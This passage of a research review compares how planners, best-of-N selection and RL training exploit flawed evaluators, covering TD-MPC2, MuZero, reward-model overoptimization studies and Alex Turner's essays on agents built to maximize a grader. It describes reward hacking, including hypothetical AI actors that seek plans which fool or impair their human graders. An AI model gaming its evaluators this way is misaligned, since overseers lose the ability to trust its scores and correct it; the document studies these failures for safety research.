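An excess of 2,159% means the estimate is more than 22 times the true value. The percentage is so high partly because the learned policy achieves so little, and even a moderate error is a large percentage of a true value close to zero. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a later test of TD-MPC2 on the same running task, in which the average return was 8 for the learned policy alone and 136 with the planner.

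The figures in the table also compare the estimates with the learned policy's return, although the planner usually chooses the actions. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares value estimates with the return of whichever policy collects the data. Adding a planner to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts through its learned policy, significantly increased overestimation and worsened performance. TD-MPC2 overestimated less than MR.Q with a planner, but its overestimates remained high on tasks where its learned policy performed better without the planner. These results link overestimation with poor planning but don't establish that one causes the other.

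### An error that the planner avoids

Optimistic errors usually attract an agent to the states it overvalues, where it can discover the errors. Lin and colleagues use a small graph to show how a planner can leave such an error uncorrected. The graph has six states, two of which end the episode. The agent knows all the rewards and plans one step ahead, but its value estimate for an end state is wrong.

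A simplified version with two starting points and two end states, G and B, shows how this works. Neither end state has any further value, but the agent estimates that B is worth 6. The rewards on the way there differ by starting point:

| Start | Planner's score for G | Planner's score for B | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 6 = 6 | G | 10 |
| Right | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 6 = 6 | B | 0 |

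When the agent starts on the left, the planner chooses correctly because the known reward of 10 outweighs the error. The agent never visits B from the left, so the estimate of 6 for B is not corrected, no matter how many episodes start there. The first time the agent starts on the right, it goes to B because of the error and gets 0 instead of 4.

An agent that simply went to the end state with the highest estimate would visit B on its first trip from the left. It would lose 10 points but correct the error before starting on the right. Planning gives a better result on the left but delays the correction. Here, one bad trip from the right is enough to correct the estimate, but Lin and colleagues argue that recovery is much harder in TD-MPC2, because value errors spread between states and influence each new version of the learned policy.

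### How much does looking ahead help?

The planner adds predicted rewards for the first few steps, so a wrong value at the end of the plan counts for less. Lin and colleagues adapt an earlier bound on how far the planner's return can fall below the best possible return. In its simpler form, with a horizon of H steps, it is

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) · (C + εₚ/2 + γᴴε_v).

Here ε_v is the largest error in the value function, measured against the best achievable values. εₚ is how far the planner falls short of the best plan under its own scores, and C covers errors in the dynamics model.

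The factor γᴴ discounts the value error. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 3, it is 0.97, so a 100-point error at the end of a plan still changes the plan's score by 97 points. The bound as a whole falls further, from 198 times the value error at a horizon of 1 to 65 times at a horizon of 3, because it includes the error only once every H steps. But TD-MPC2 replans at every step and uses the value function each time. For such a planner, it is safer to use the more cautious claim in Lin and colleagues' main text, that lookahead reduces the dependence on value errors by at least a factor of γᴴ⁻¹. That factor is 0.98 here, a reduction of just 2%.

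Dynamics errors have a larger effect in longer plans. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values between 0 and 100, C roughly triples between horizons 1 and 3, which cancels the improvement in the factor before the brackets. The bound also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so it gives no protection against a reward model that overrates a plan's first three steps, or against a value function that has learned the reward model's mistakes.

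Lin and colleagues derive another bound on the gap between the planner's return and the learned policy's return. With their settings, the bound permits a gap in one round of training to become about 66 times as large in the next. This doesn't show that the gap will widen, and they call the bound quite loose.

Their experiment with different horizons is more informative. On the humanoid running task, the value error with a horizon of 1 grew almost steadily over two million training steps. With a horizon of 3, the error grew faster at first and then more slowly, and the robot eventually performed better than with a horizon of 1. Both versions heavily overestimated values throughout training.

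### Bringing the learned policy closer to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy keeps the learned policy close to the actions that the planner has tried. TD-MPC2 trains the policy to maximize the value estimate plus a small bonus for randomness. They add a third term, so that the policy maximizes the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s),

where μ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action in state s. An action that the planner would almost never choose has a very low log μ, so it needs a very high value estimate to compensate. The constraint changes fewer than ten lines of code. Lin and colleagues switch it on only after the value estimates have reached a minimum scale, because early in training it sometimes held back exploration.

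On humanoid tasks with 61 numbers per action, the constraint more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return after two million steps. On seven somewhat simpler tasks, the average improved only slightly, with clear gains on three dog tasks and little change on the humanoid tasks in that group. The constraint also brought value estimates much closer to the true returns on all four tasks in the table of overestimates.

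On two tasks, Lin and colleagues also tried a much weaker constraint and a policy that copied the planner without using the value estimates. Both worked nearly as well. Avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact balance between values and imitation. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on the constraint but also changes the value function's training target and the value that the planner adds at the end of each plan.

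Apart from a bonus for randomness, BMPC trains its policy only to imitate the planner. It trains the value function to evaluate that policy, using the learned model to predict the reward and next state for the policy's own action. Over seven difficult tasks, it needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a set score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. On one set of benchmarks, its policy performed almost as well without the planner as with it.

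Wang and colleagues tested where this improvement came from. The imitating policy didn't improve performance when they used it only to suggest plans and left value learning unchanged, but it did when they also used it to train the value function. This supports the view that value learning is the weak point in TD-MPC2, though they didn't measure the value errors directly.

Spieler and Behnke measured value errors on a task called Dog Run and found them smaller for BMPC than for TD-MPC2. But their results complicate Lin and colleagues' account, because TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end, and the errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues reported. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the cause may be more complex than systematic overestimation. They trained each agent only three times, and Dog Run is not one of the four tasks in Lin and colleagues'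 table.

They also tested how accurately TD-MPC2's value function estimated the value of episodes from BMPC's stronger policy. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner gave nearly every episode the same value, which was far too low. The version trained with the MPPI planner also underestimated the episodes, but by much less. So the planner leaves some of the learned policy's actions untested, but it also finds good behaviour that the learned policy would have missed. Collecting data without the planner would remove the mismatch, but the training data would then lack examples of that behaviour.

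Neither the constraint nor imitation corrects a wrong reward model. Both pull the policy towards the planner's choices, and the planner chooses plans that the reward model scores highly. BMPC also uses predicted rewards in its value targets. In all these experiments, the agents trained their reward predictors on true rewards from the environment.

### How the prior restrains search

In MuZero, the policy prior can keep the search away from an overrated action. Suppose a state has two actions, and the prior gives the first 99% and the second 1%. Every pass through the first returns a value of 0.5 on the search's scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator would wrongly give the second a value of 1, but only once the search tries it. Until then, its value counts as zero, so only the exploration bonus in MuZero's selection formula can make the search try it.

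This bonus is about 0.09 after 50 passes and about 0.37 after 800, still below the 0.5 for the familiar action. The search first tries the overrated action after about 1,600 passes, twice as many as MuZero uses per move in board games. If the prior gave both actions 50%, the search would try both within the first few passes and soon favour the overrated one.

This restraint is useful if the evaluator makes its worst errors on actions to which the prior gives low probability. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does. The researchers trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks, which were the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states the agents had visited, the researchers ran every possible sequence of four or eight actions in the true environment and compared the rewards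 with the model's predictions.

In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This makes sense because the model had learned from the behaviour of earlier versions of the agent. The errors also grew with the number of predicted steps, even for the agent's own behaviour.

He and colleagues also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A search with such a model may overlook a better policy because the model doesn't evaluate it as better, and more passes don't solve this problem.

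They then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. To test the dynamics and reward predictions alone, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. With both changes, search failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. On Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics and rewards.

With the original prior, search improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, search with the prior also stayed closer to familiar actions, and the model more accurately predicted rewards along the paths the search simulated. This supports the explanation that the prior limits exposure to model errors.

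The Breakout result is less clear. Removing the prior can harm a search even when the model is perfect, because the search wastes passes on bad moves. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the true environment in place of the learned model. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior made a larger difference with the learned model than with the true environment, as one would expect if the prior also protects against model errors. On Breakout it did not, so the failure there may have more to do with the difficulty of searching without guidance.

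These tests don't show that MuZero would fail without a prior if it kept its value network. The complete agent, with both networks, performed substantially better than its policy alone throughout training. He et al. suspect that some of this improvement comes from the value network rather than the model.

The prior also can't restrain the search from errors it has already learned from earlier visit counts.

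### The cost of a poor prior

A low prior can keep the search from trying a good action as well as an overrated one. If the action with a 1% prior in the example were the best, the search would still not try it in the first 1,600 passes.

Spieler and Behnke's experiments show how much a planner can depend on its prior. Their planner, Dream-MPC, takes five plans from the learned policy and improves each by one gradient step. MPPI compares 512 plans in each of at least six rounds and adds many random ones to those from the policy. They tested both planners with trained TD-MPC2 agents, whose policies are weak, and trained BMPC agents, whose policies are stronger. The table gives average returns for eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and seven humanoid tasks. It leaves out an eighth humanoid task, Reach, because its large scores would dominate the average.

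| Agent and tasks | Policy alone | Dream-MPC | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, Control Suite | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| BMPC, Control Suite | 706 | 725 | 711 |
| TD-MPC2, humanoid | 34 | 40 | 150 |
| BMPC, humanoid | 187 | 377 | 289 |

With the weak policy, a planner that stays close to the prior misses most of what MPPI gains by searching more widely, but with the stronger policy, Dream-MPC outperforms MPPI. The two agents also have different value functions, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

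A penalty for uncertainty didn't make up for a weak policy either. Spieler and Behnke penalized plans on which the value networks disagreed. With BMPC on Dog Run, disagreement was a good warning sign, since episodes with more of it had much lower returns. But when they added the penalty to MPPI in trained TD-MPC2 agents, the agents' average score fell in all three groups of tasks. On Reach, where the humanoid has to touch a point with its hand, it fell from 5,037 to 399.

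Removing the prior altogether was far worse on difficult tasks. Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's five plans with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps instead of one. On a humanoid running task with 24 numbers per action, BMPC's return under Dream-MPC dropped from 531 to 7, although the policy alone scored 458. On Acrobot, where each action is a single number, it dropped only from 596 to 554. Random plans for the humanoid's many joints rarely contain anything like a running stride, so the planner may have had no good plan to improve. The humanoid result therefore doesn't prove that the planner exploited its evaluator.

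## Which arrangement exploits the same flawed evaluator more?

A fair comparison would give search and training the same evaluator, dynamics model and starting policy, and let both optimize equally hard. None of the robot studies described so far does this. Bakshi and Bose searched with flawed reward models but trained no policy on them, while Luo and colleagues trained policies but did not search. Language and image models allow a closer comparison because developers can use the same reward model either to pick among finished outputs or to train the policy that produces them. In the closest comparison, training did not clearly exploit the evaluator more than selection did when both reached the same evaluator score. But training can move much further from the starting policy, so it has more opportunity to reach outputs that the evaluator overrates.

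An agent that collects its own data ends up with its own dynamics model, so a difference in results may come from the data. A search that starts from a better policy has better proposals to choose from. Optimizing "equally hard" can mean using the same amount of computing, moving the same distance from the starting policy, or reaching the same score from the evaluator, and these measures can disagree. Whoever judges the true result needs a standard that doesn't share the evaluator's errors, or exploitation will count as success.

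### One step of improvement or all of it

Alver and Precup's original comparison looks at how far the simplest planners, which store values in tables, improve a policy. Decision-time planning improves the current policy by one step, because it tries each action in the model and assumes that the old policy takes over afterwards. Background planning keeps improving the policy until it is the best one according to the model. Its policy therefore always scores at least as high in the model as the one from decision-time planning. Background planning also does at least as well in the real environment if that ordering holds there, but decision-time planning does at least as well if the ordering is reversed.

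In the corridor example, docking at one end truly earns 5 points, and the reward model wrongly gives 10 for pushing a button at the other end. Suppose the starting policy always drives to the dock. After one step of improvement, the robot pushes the button only if it is already in the button's cell. Anywhere else, a step towards the button would only delay docking, because the starting policy would then turn the robot back. With full improvement, the robot can also plan a long drive that ends with a push. Four steps from either end, the predicted values are 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 for the button and 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3 for the dock, so the robot heads for the button and earns nothing. The one-step policy earns 3.3 from the same position. If the button really were worth 10 points, full improvement would earn 6.6 and the one-step policy would still earn 3.3.

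The smaller improvement is safer here only because it stops early. If the improved policy becomes the starting point for another round in the same model, the policy's action in the cell next to the button switches as well. After five rounds, the robot also heads for the button from the middle of the corridor. The propositions also don't establish how often a learned model ranks the two policies wrongly. Alver and Precup illustrated them with hand-designed models of a small gridworld.

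A retitled version of the study, *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, changes the simple case so that the policy guiding the imagined rollouts improves as the agent learns. Alver and Precup prove that both planners perform equally well once the best policy in each learned model is also the best in the real environment. The two did perform equally in a gridworld test averaged over 50 runs. But the proof does not cover the case that matters most here, a learned model whose best policy is still a bad one in the real environment.

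Alver and Precup predicted that, with neural networks, decision-time planning would do as well as background planning or better. Their decision-time planner trains its value network only on real steps. Their background planner also trains on simulated steps, and steps from an early, inaccurate model can do lasting damage to the network. In four small mazes, the decision-time planner matched or beat the background planner, even after the background planner's model had become good enough to yield an optimal policy. Both planners also trained on mazes with randomly placed lava and then faced new ones. The decision-time planner did better at every difficulty because it could still improve its choices by searching.

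Unlike most comparisons, these experiments hold the network architecture and learning algorithm fixed. However, each agent learned its dynamics model from its own experience, and only one used extra computation to choose each action. The environment also supplied the true reward. The results therefore show how simulated data can damage a value network, but they don't show which planner exploits a wrong reward model more.

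### One reward model, two uses

Best-of-N allows a clean comparison of two uses of one evaluator. But it ranks finished outputs and has no dynamics model, so it can't reproduce errors in predicted states or the effects of replanning after every action.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the classic comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured the true result with the large one.

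The true reward first rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in true reward and α and β are constants fitted for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

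The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL to reach its peak.

This does not show that training exploits the reward model more slowly. KL measures any change in the policy, including changes that affect neither the learned nor the true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of N. In training, each step builds on the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different methods. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing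 Lens* (2025) cites earlier work finding that best-of-N often achieves a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning does, but the same objection applies to that comparison.

When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the learned reward model, the curves were much more alike. Training had the larger gap between learned and true reward at first, but its true reward later peaked higher than that of best-of-N. By the standard above, this is a fairly good comparison, since both methods used the same evaluator and starting policy, and the score reached is a sensible measure of effort. However, the true reward came from another reward model instead of people, and the experiments used mostly default settings for one training algorithm, so the higher peak may not hold in other set-ups.

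### Selection rules that stand in for training

A training run may fall short of the ideal policy for its objective. Researchers can avoid this gap by computing that policy directly, using the exponential weights described earlier.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did this with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true scores and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward each method reached grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-N and 99.1% under exponential weights.

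Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt. The limit assumes that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed. It applies whether a developer selects outputs or trains a policy, as long as the comparisons are the only information about quality. If K is large and p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Optimizing further by either method can't make up for missing information about what people prefer.

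Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, imitate the ideal trained policy at run time. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-N sampling in which N is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the starting policy exceeds the ideal policy's by at most 0.007.

This near-equivalence holds when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers can get this spread by replacing any scores with their ranks. But training normally uses the raw scores, so a few extremely high ones would count for much more than they do as ranks. Neither study trained a policy, and Aouad and colleagues name policy training as a next step.

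### A trained image model against sixteen tries

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares selection with a policy that developers had trained. The starting model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The trained policy is a public version of it that was trained with reinforcement learning on the GenEval reward, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts, 258 of which use only objects that GenEval can recognize. On those 258, the same reward can also be used to pick the highest-scoring image from the starting model.

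| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one image | 27.2% |
| Starting model, best of 16 by the GenEval reward | 43.2% |
| Starting model, best of 16 by a vision-language model | 46.0% |
| Starting model, best of 16 by a perfect picker | 67.0% |
| Model trained on the GenEval reward, one image | 54.6% |

An image counts as correct if two automatic judges both accept it, and the perfect picker has access to their verdicts. The GenEval reward helped more as a training signal than as a picker, and choosing from 32 images instead of 16 didn't close the gap. Both uses improved on the starting model, so the reward's errors did no net harm in either. However, training took far more compute, about 2,000 GPU-hours according to the owner of the training code.

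One judge works much like the GenEval reward, so Bhatnagar also had people check the images for all 398 prompts, using the best-of-16 images picked by the vision-language model. They judged these images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than a single image from the trained model. The gap was 10.8 points with the detector-based judge. With a judge that was itself a vision-language model, the selected images scored 0.5 points better.

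The judges' mistakes show how a comparison can hide exploitation. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong images the picker chose, but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images. A similar model had preferred each chosen image to 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have flaws that such models overlook. The detector-based judge had a different bias, accepting 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of those the picker chose. Bhatnagar therefore recommends checking selected images by hand, or using a judge unlike both the training reward and the picker.

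The trained model's advantage came almost entirely from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. When people judged the images, the best of 16 was about 37 points behind the trained model on these prompts. It was 2 points ahead on the rest, but that lead could be chance. The starting model rarely draws the right layout, so there is often no correct image to pick. In up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting model never solved, and the starting model solved 3 that the trained model never solved. With 1,024 tries, the starting model solved 10 of those 20.

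Training thus made some very rare outputs common. This helps when the reward is good, but training could also make a rare output common because the reward overrates it. These increases also suggest that the exponential weights of the previous section describe training only roughly. If the reward cleanly separated right images from wrong ones, those weights would multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. Bhatnagar calculates that multiplying the odds equally would have made 61.5% of images correct across all prompts, but the trained model reached 68.0%.

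The number of samples needed to match training varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Bhatnagar's figure is 7.5 images with a perfect picker. For programs that draw pictures, *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates between 1 million and 100 million samples, compared with the 100 to 1,000 it cites for mathematics. The estimate for drawing programs extrapolates from fitted lines far beyond the number of samples the researchers generated.

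Developers can also select from a trained model's outputs, which raised Bhatnagar's model from 68.0% to 77.8%. But *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes how training on checkable rewards can make best-of-N selection worse when N is large. It proposes training the policy directly for the best result among several outputs rather than the average.

### Limiting selection

Khalaf and colleagues claim that as N grows, the true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If this were so, a developer could raise N until the true reward stops improving. Their theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they rank between the 40th and 90th percentiles by score, or between the 99th and the 99.9th, and are worth 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the selected output is then

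0.9ᴺ − 0.4ᴺ + 0.999ᴺ − 0.99ᴺ.

It rises from 0.51 at N = 1 to 0.69 at N = 3, drops to 0.27 at N = 25, recovers to 0.70 at N = 256 and falls to 0.05 at N = 3,000. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

Khalaf and colleagues use the claim in HedgeTune, a procedure that takes a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores and finds the setting at which more optimization stops helping. They tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one. HedgeTune located the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. The best setting was no selection if a reward model conflicted with the true reward from the start. The procedure needs true scores for some outputs, as does the calibrated search strength in the robot experiments.

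In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block describe a method that doesn't require true scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward model's score. Best-of-N then picks the answer with the highest corrected score.

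They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, after training the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
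| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The method detects unfamiliar answers, not wrong ones. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A common mistake in the requested format would get a much smaller penalty. A predictor that reproduced the features more accurately worked less well, because it predicted unusual answers too accurately.

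These results apply to selection from a fixed policy. If the policy were trained on the corrected scores, its typical answers would change, and it could learn mistakes that the predictor treats as familiar. Yu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### How much opportunity each arrangement has

Search can query the evaluator more often than training does and still exploit it less. Best-of-16 makes 16 million queries over a million requests, but each request starts from the same policy. Each round of training starts from the result of the last, and Luo and colleagues' robot policies learned to open the wrong drawer from only 5,040 attempts per run.

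Suppose one output in a million mistakenly gets the highest score. Best-of-16 returns it about 16 times in a million requests. Now suppose training makes the policy reproduce the selected outputs in the same proportions, and the procedure is repeated. Each of the 16 new samples is already equivalent to the best of 16, so the second round is equivalent to picking the best of 256 samples from the original policy. Five rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 16⁵, or about a million, and the overrated output then makes up 65% of what the policy produces.

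Real training uses too few samples to follow this calculation exactly. With 5,000 samples in the first round, the chance of sampling the one-in-a-million output is 0.5%. Training is more likely to find it if similar, more common outputs also score too highly and lead the policy towards it.

Best-of-N scores only outputs from the starting policy, so the evaluator's errors on other outputs do no harm. Training gradually shifts the policy, so the evaluator may end up scoring outputs unlike anything in its training data. A robot that searches at every step falls in between. Its proposals start near a fixed policy, but its actions can take it into unfamiliar states, as when the arm in the drawer task rose into a corner that the data didn't cover.

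Switching off the picker in best-of-N also restores the starting policy, whereas a trained policy keeps what it learned from the evaluator's errors.

After deployment, however, a trained policy no longer uses the evaluator, while a system that searches keeps optimizing against it on requests that nobody has tested. This can severely reduce accuracy, which fell to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard when the reward model was used to choose from 512 answers. The trained policy may also behave badly on new requests, but it doesn't search for new errors in the evaluator. But it also can't use search to adapt, which helped Alver and Precup's planner in unfamiliar mazes.

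Computing costs also affect how long this exposure lasts. In Bhatnagar's measurements, best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds of computing per prompt and the trained model takes 1.75, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training are recovered after about 134,000 prompts. A busy service therefore has a financial reason to move from selection to training, even if its evaluator has not become more reliable.

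## Does the danger lie in searching or in aiming at high evaluations?

The studies so far relate exploitation to how strongly a system optimizes against its evaluator. In a series of essays from 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the main danger lies in what the agent is trying to achieve. In his view, an agent built to get high evaluations necessarily searches for its evaluator's mistakes, but an agent can search for good plans without doing so.

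### An agent built to get high grades

Suppose developers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. In the design Turner criticizes, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each would produce. The developers train the actor to look for the plan that the grader scores highest.

Turner's first premise is that this actor aims at the grade and cares about diamonds only as far as they raise it. If one plan would make a million diamonds and gets a grade of 1 million, while another would make none but gets 10 million because of a flaw in the grader, the actor prefers the second plan and is right to by its own standard.

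The second premise is that such plans exist, and that there are more of them the further ahead the actor plans. The robot with four possible moves has 256 plans of four steps but about a trillion plans of 20 steps. A search through all of them can go wrong if even one fools the grader. Long plans can also do things that short ones can't. Turner imagines a grader made up of enhanced humans who study each plan for 5,000 years. He argues that exponentially many plans would include one that impairs their thinking and makes them report a huge number.

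Third, Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train one that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He expects the same problem with simple goals such as planting flowers, because the actor exploits the grading whatever the goal is. One correspondent objected that a grader could give a score of 1 to a single sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and narrowed his claim to plans that people want but could not have specified themselves.

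The last premise is that an agent could instead plan because it values diamonds. Turner concludes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

Turner's argument concerns only agents for which the grader's output is the main or only thing they optimize, as he clarified in December 2022 after several readers had taken him to reject all use of graders. It isn't about developers who use a grader to train an agent, or about agents that tamper with the machinery that computes their reward, since the grader could be a mathematical function that no computer ever runs. The argument applies to someone whose only goal in life is to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun, but not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds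 most fun.

### Two children

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first, evaluation-child and value-child behave alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. His model of her now gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he spends a little less effort on schoolwork. When he is much smarter, he works out how she evaluates plans. He might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head at a certain angle makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could find the same trick, but he has no reason to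 look for it, because scribbling isn't hard work.

Value-child still plans. In Turner's account of a school morning, value-child's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that he will daydream in maths class if he stays. He therefore asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. He compares possible futures by how much work he will get done, without trying to find a plan that he will rate highly.

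Turner thinks of values as many small influences on decisions, each strengthened by past rewards in certain situations. A person who values candy may reach for it when he sees it, make a detour to buy it when he is hungry, and salivate when someone mentions it. If he stopped salivating, he would still value candy. But when an agent maximizes an evaluator over all plans, a single overrated plan can determine the outcome.

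Value-child can also think about his own thinking. An agent that values diamonds can predict that looking for plans that trick its own judgement will leave it with fewer diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make diamonds instead. Turner expects smart agents with almost any values to avoid fooling themselves for the same reason.

### Is it safer to consider only a few plans?

Turner points out that people usually consider about three plans rather than all possible ones. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that considering so few plans provides no safety by itself. Three plans out of trillions are not a random sample, so somebody has to explain what process produced them and why it favours good ones.

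Liu and colleagues' maze experiment supports his view, since the same world model could rank eight plans from the training data but not eight that an optimizer had produced.

Turner answers that training shapes the process that generates plans as well as the one that judges them. An agent rewarded for making diamonds learns to come up with ideas about diamonds. An agent rewarded for high grades would instead learn to come up with ideas about the grader, such as studying how the grader works.

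He also sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, samples five changes, and accepts a change if the world model predicts more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. To Shah, this looked like exactly what Turner had warned against, since the loop only raises the output of a function that scores plans. Turner replied that small improvements to plans from a well-trained generator behave very differently from a search over all plans for the highest score. He compared the small improvements to neural network training, which reduces a loss step by step but doesn't reliably find its lowest possible value. He admitted that he had no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent.

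In the same discussion, Wei Dai doubted that human-like planning is safe. He argued that people consider few plans and have values of the kind Turner describes, yet still invent crazy ideologies and join cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and would come across dangerous ideas as often. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had optimized the ideas to win over their victims. But he accepted that some people deceive themselves without anyone else's influence, and said he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

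### Can training on ratings produce the right values?

Shah's second objection is to the premise that the mother could raise value-child instead. If she could give her son exactly the right values, the problem would be solved, but she has to shape them with rewards, and she can reward the wrong thing. She might get an "almost-value-child" who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

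The same can happen with diamonds. Suppose that during training the AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, and the person giving the rewards mistakes it for real diamonds. The reward then strengthens whatever led the AI to show the picture. If this happens often enough, the AI will come to value pictures of diamonds. Its goal will then be a product of the rater's mistake, even though it doesn't care about anyone's ratings.

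Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. Two people can care about school in slightly different ways and both do well. Shah agrees, but says graders don't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the actor can't exploit their remaining errors. He also thinks the danger is a value that points at something else, such as pictures or clear quartz, which the agent then pursues with all its intelligence, so he considers a missing habit the wrong example.

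Charles Foster defended Turner's distinction by arguing that an agent that aims at high grades needs more to go right than one that aims at diamonds. Both need the right motivation, but the first also needs a grader that it can't exploit. The agent that aims at diamonds can use its intelligence to evaluate plans and avoid mistakes, while the other uses its intelligence to get around the grader. Shah replied that two small problems may be easier to solve than one big one.

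They also disagreed about what happens after training. The person who trains value-child has to judge only what the child does during training, while a grader has to withstand every plan evaluation-child ever thinks of, even after he becomes much smarter. This seems to favour value-child. However, Shah doubts that an agent's values would safely survive a large increase in its intelligence. He also thinks a good grader could see the reasoning behind a plan and reject plans that make the agent smarter without improving the grader to match.

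Turner says he and Shah differ mainly over how hard it is to give an agent the intended motivation. Turner thinks this is much harder for an agent that aims at grades. He understands Shah to think it is about equally hard whether or not the agent aims at grades.

### A grader inside the agent

Turner also objects that the first design puts two parts of one system in conflict, since the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries to resist. An agent that values diamonds doesn't have this conflict.

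Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, answered that the conflict remains and seems to disappear only if one forgets the programmer. The programmer and the trained agent both want diamonds, but each has its own understanding of what diamonds are. Where those understandings differ, the agent may find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, and the programmer will see an exploited loophole. Shah made the same point about the combined system of a person and an AI.

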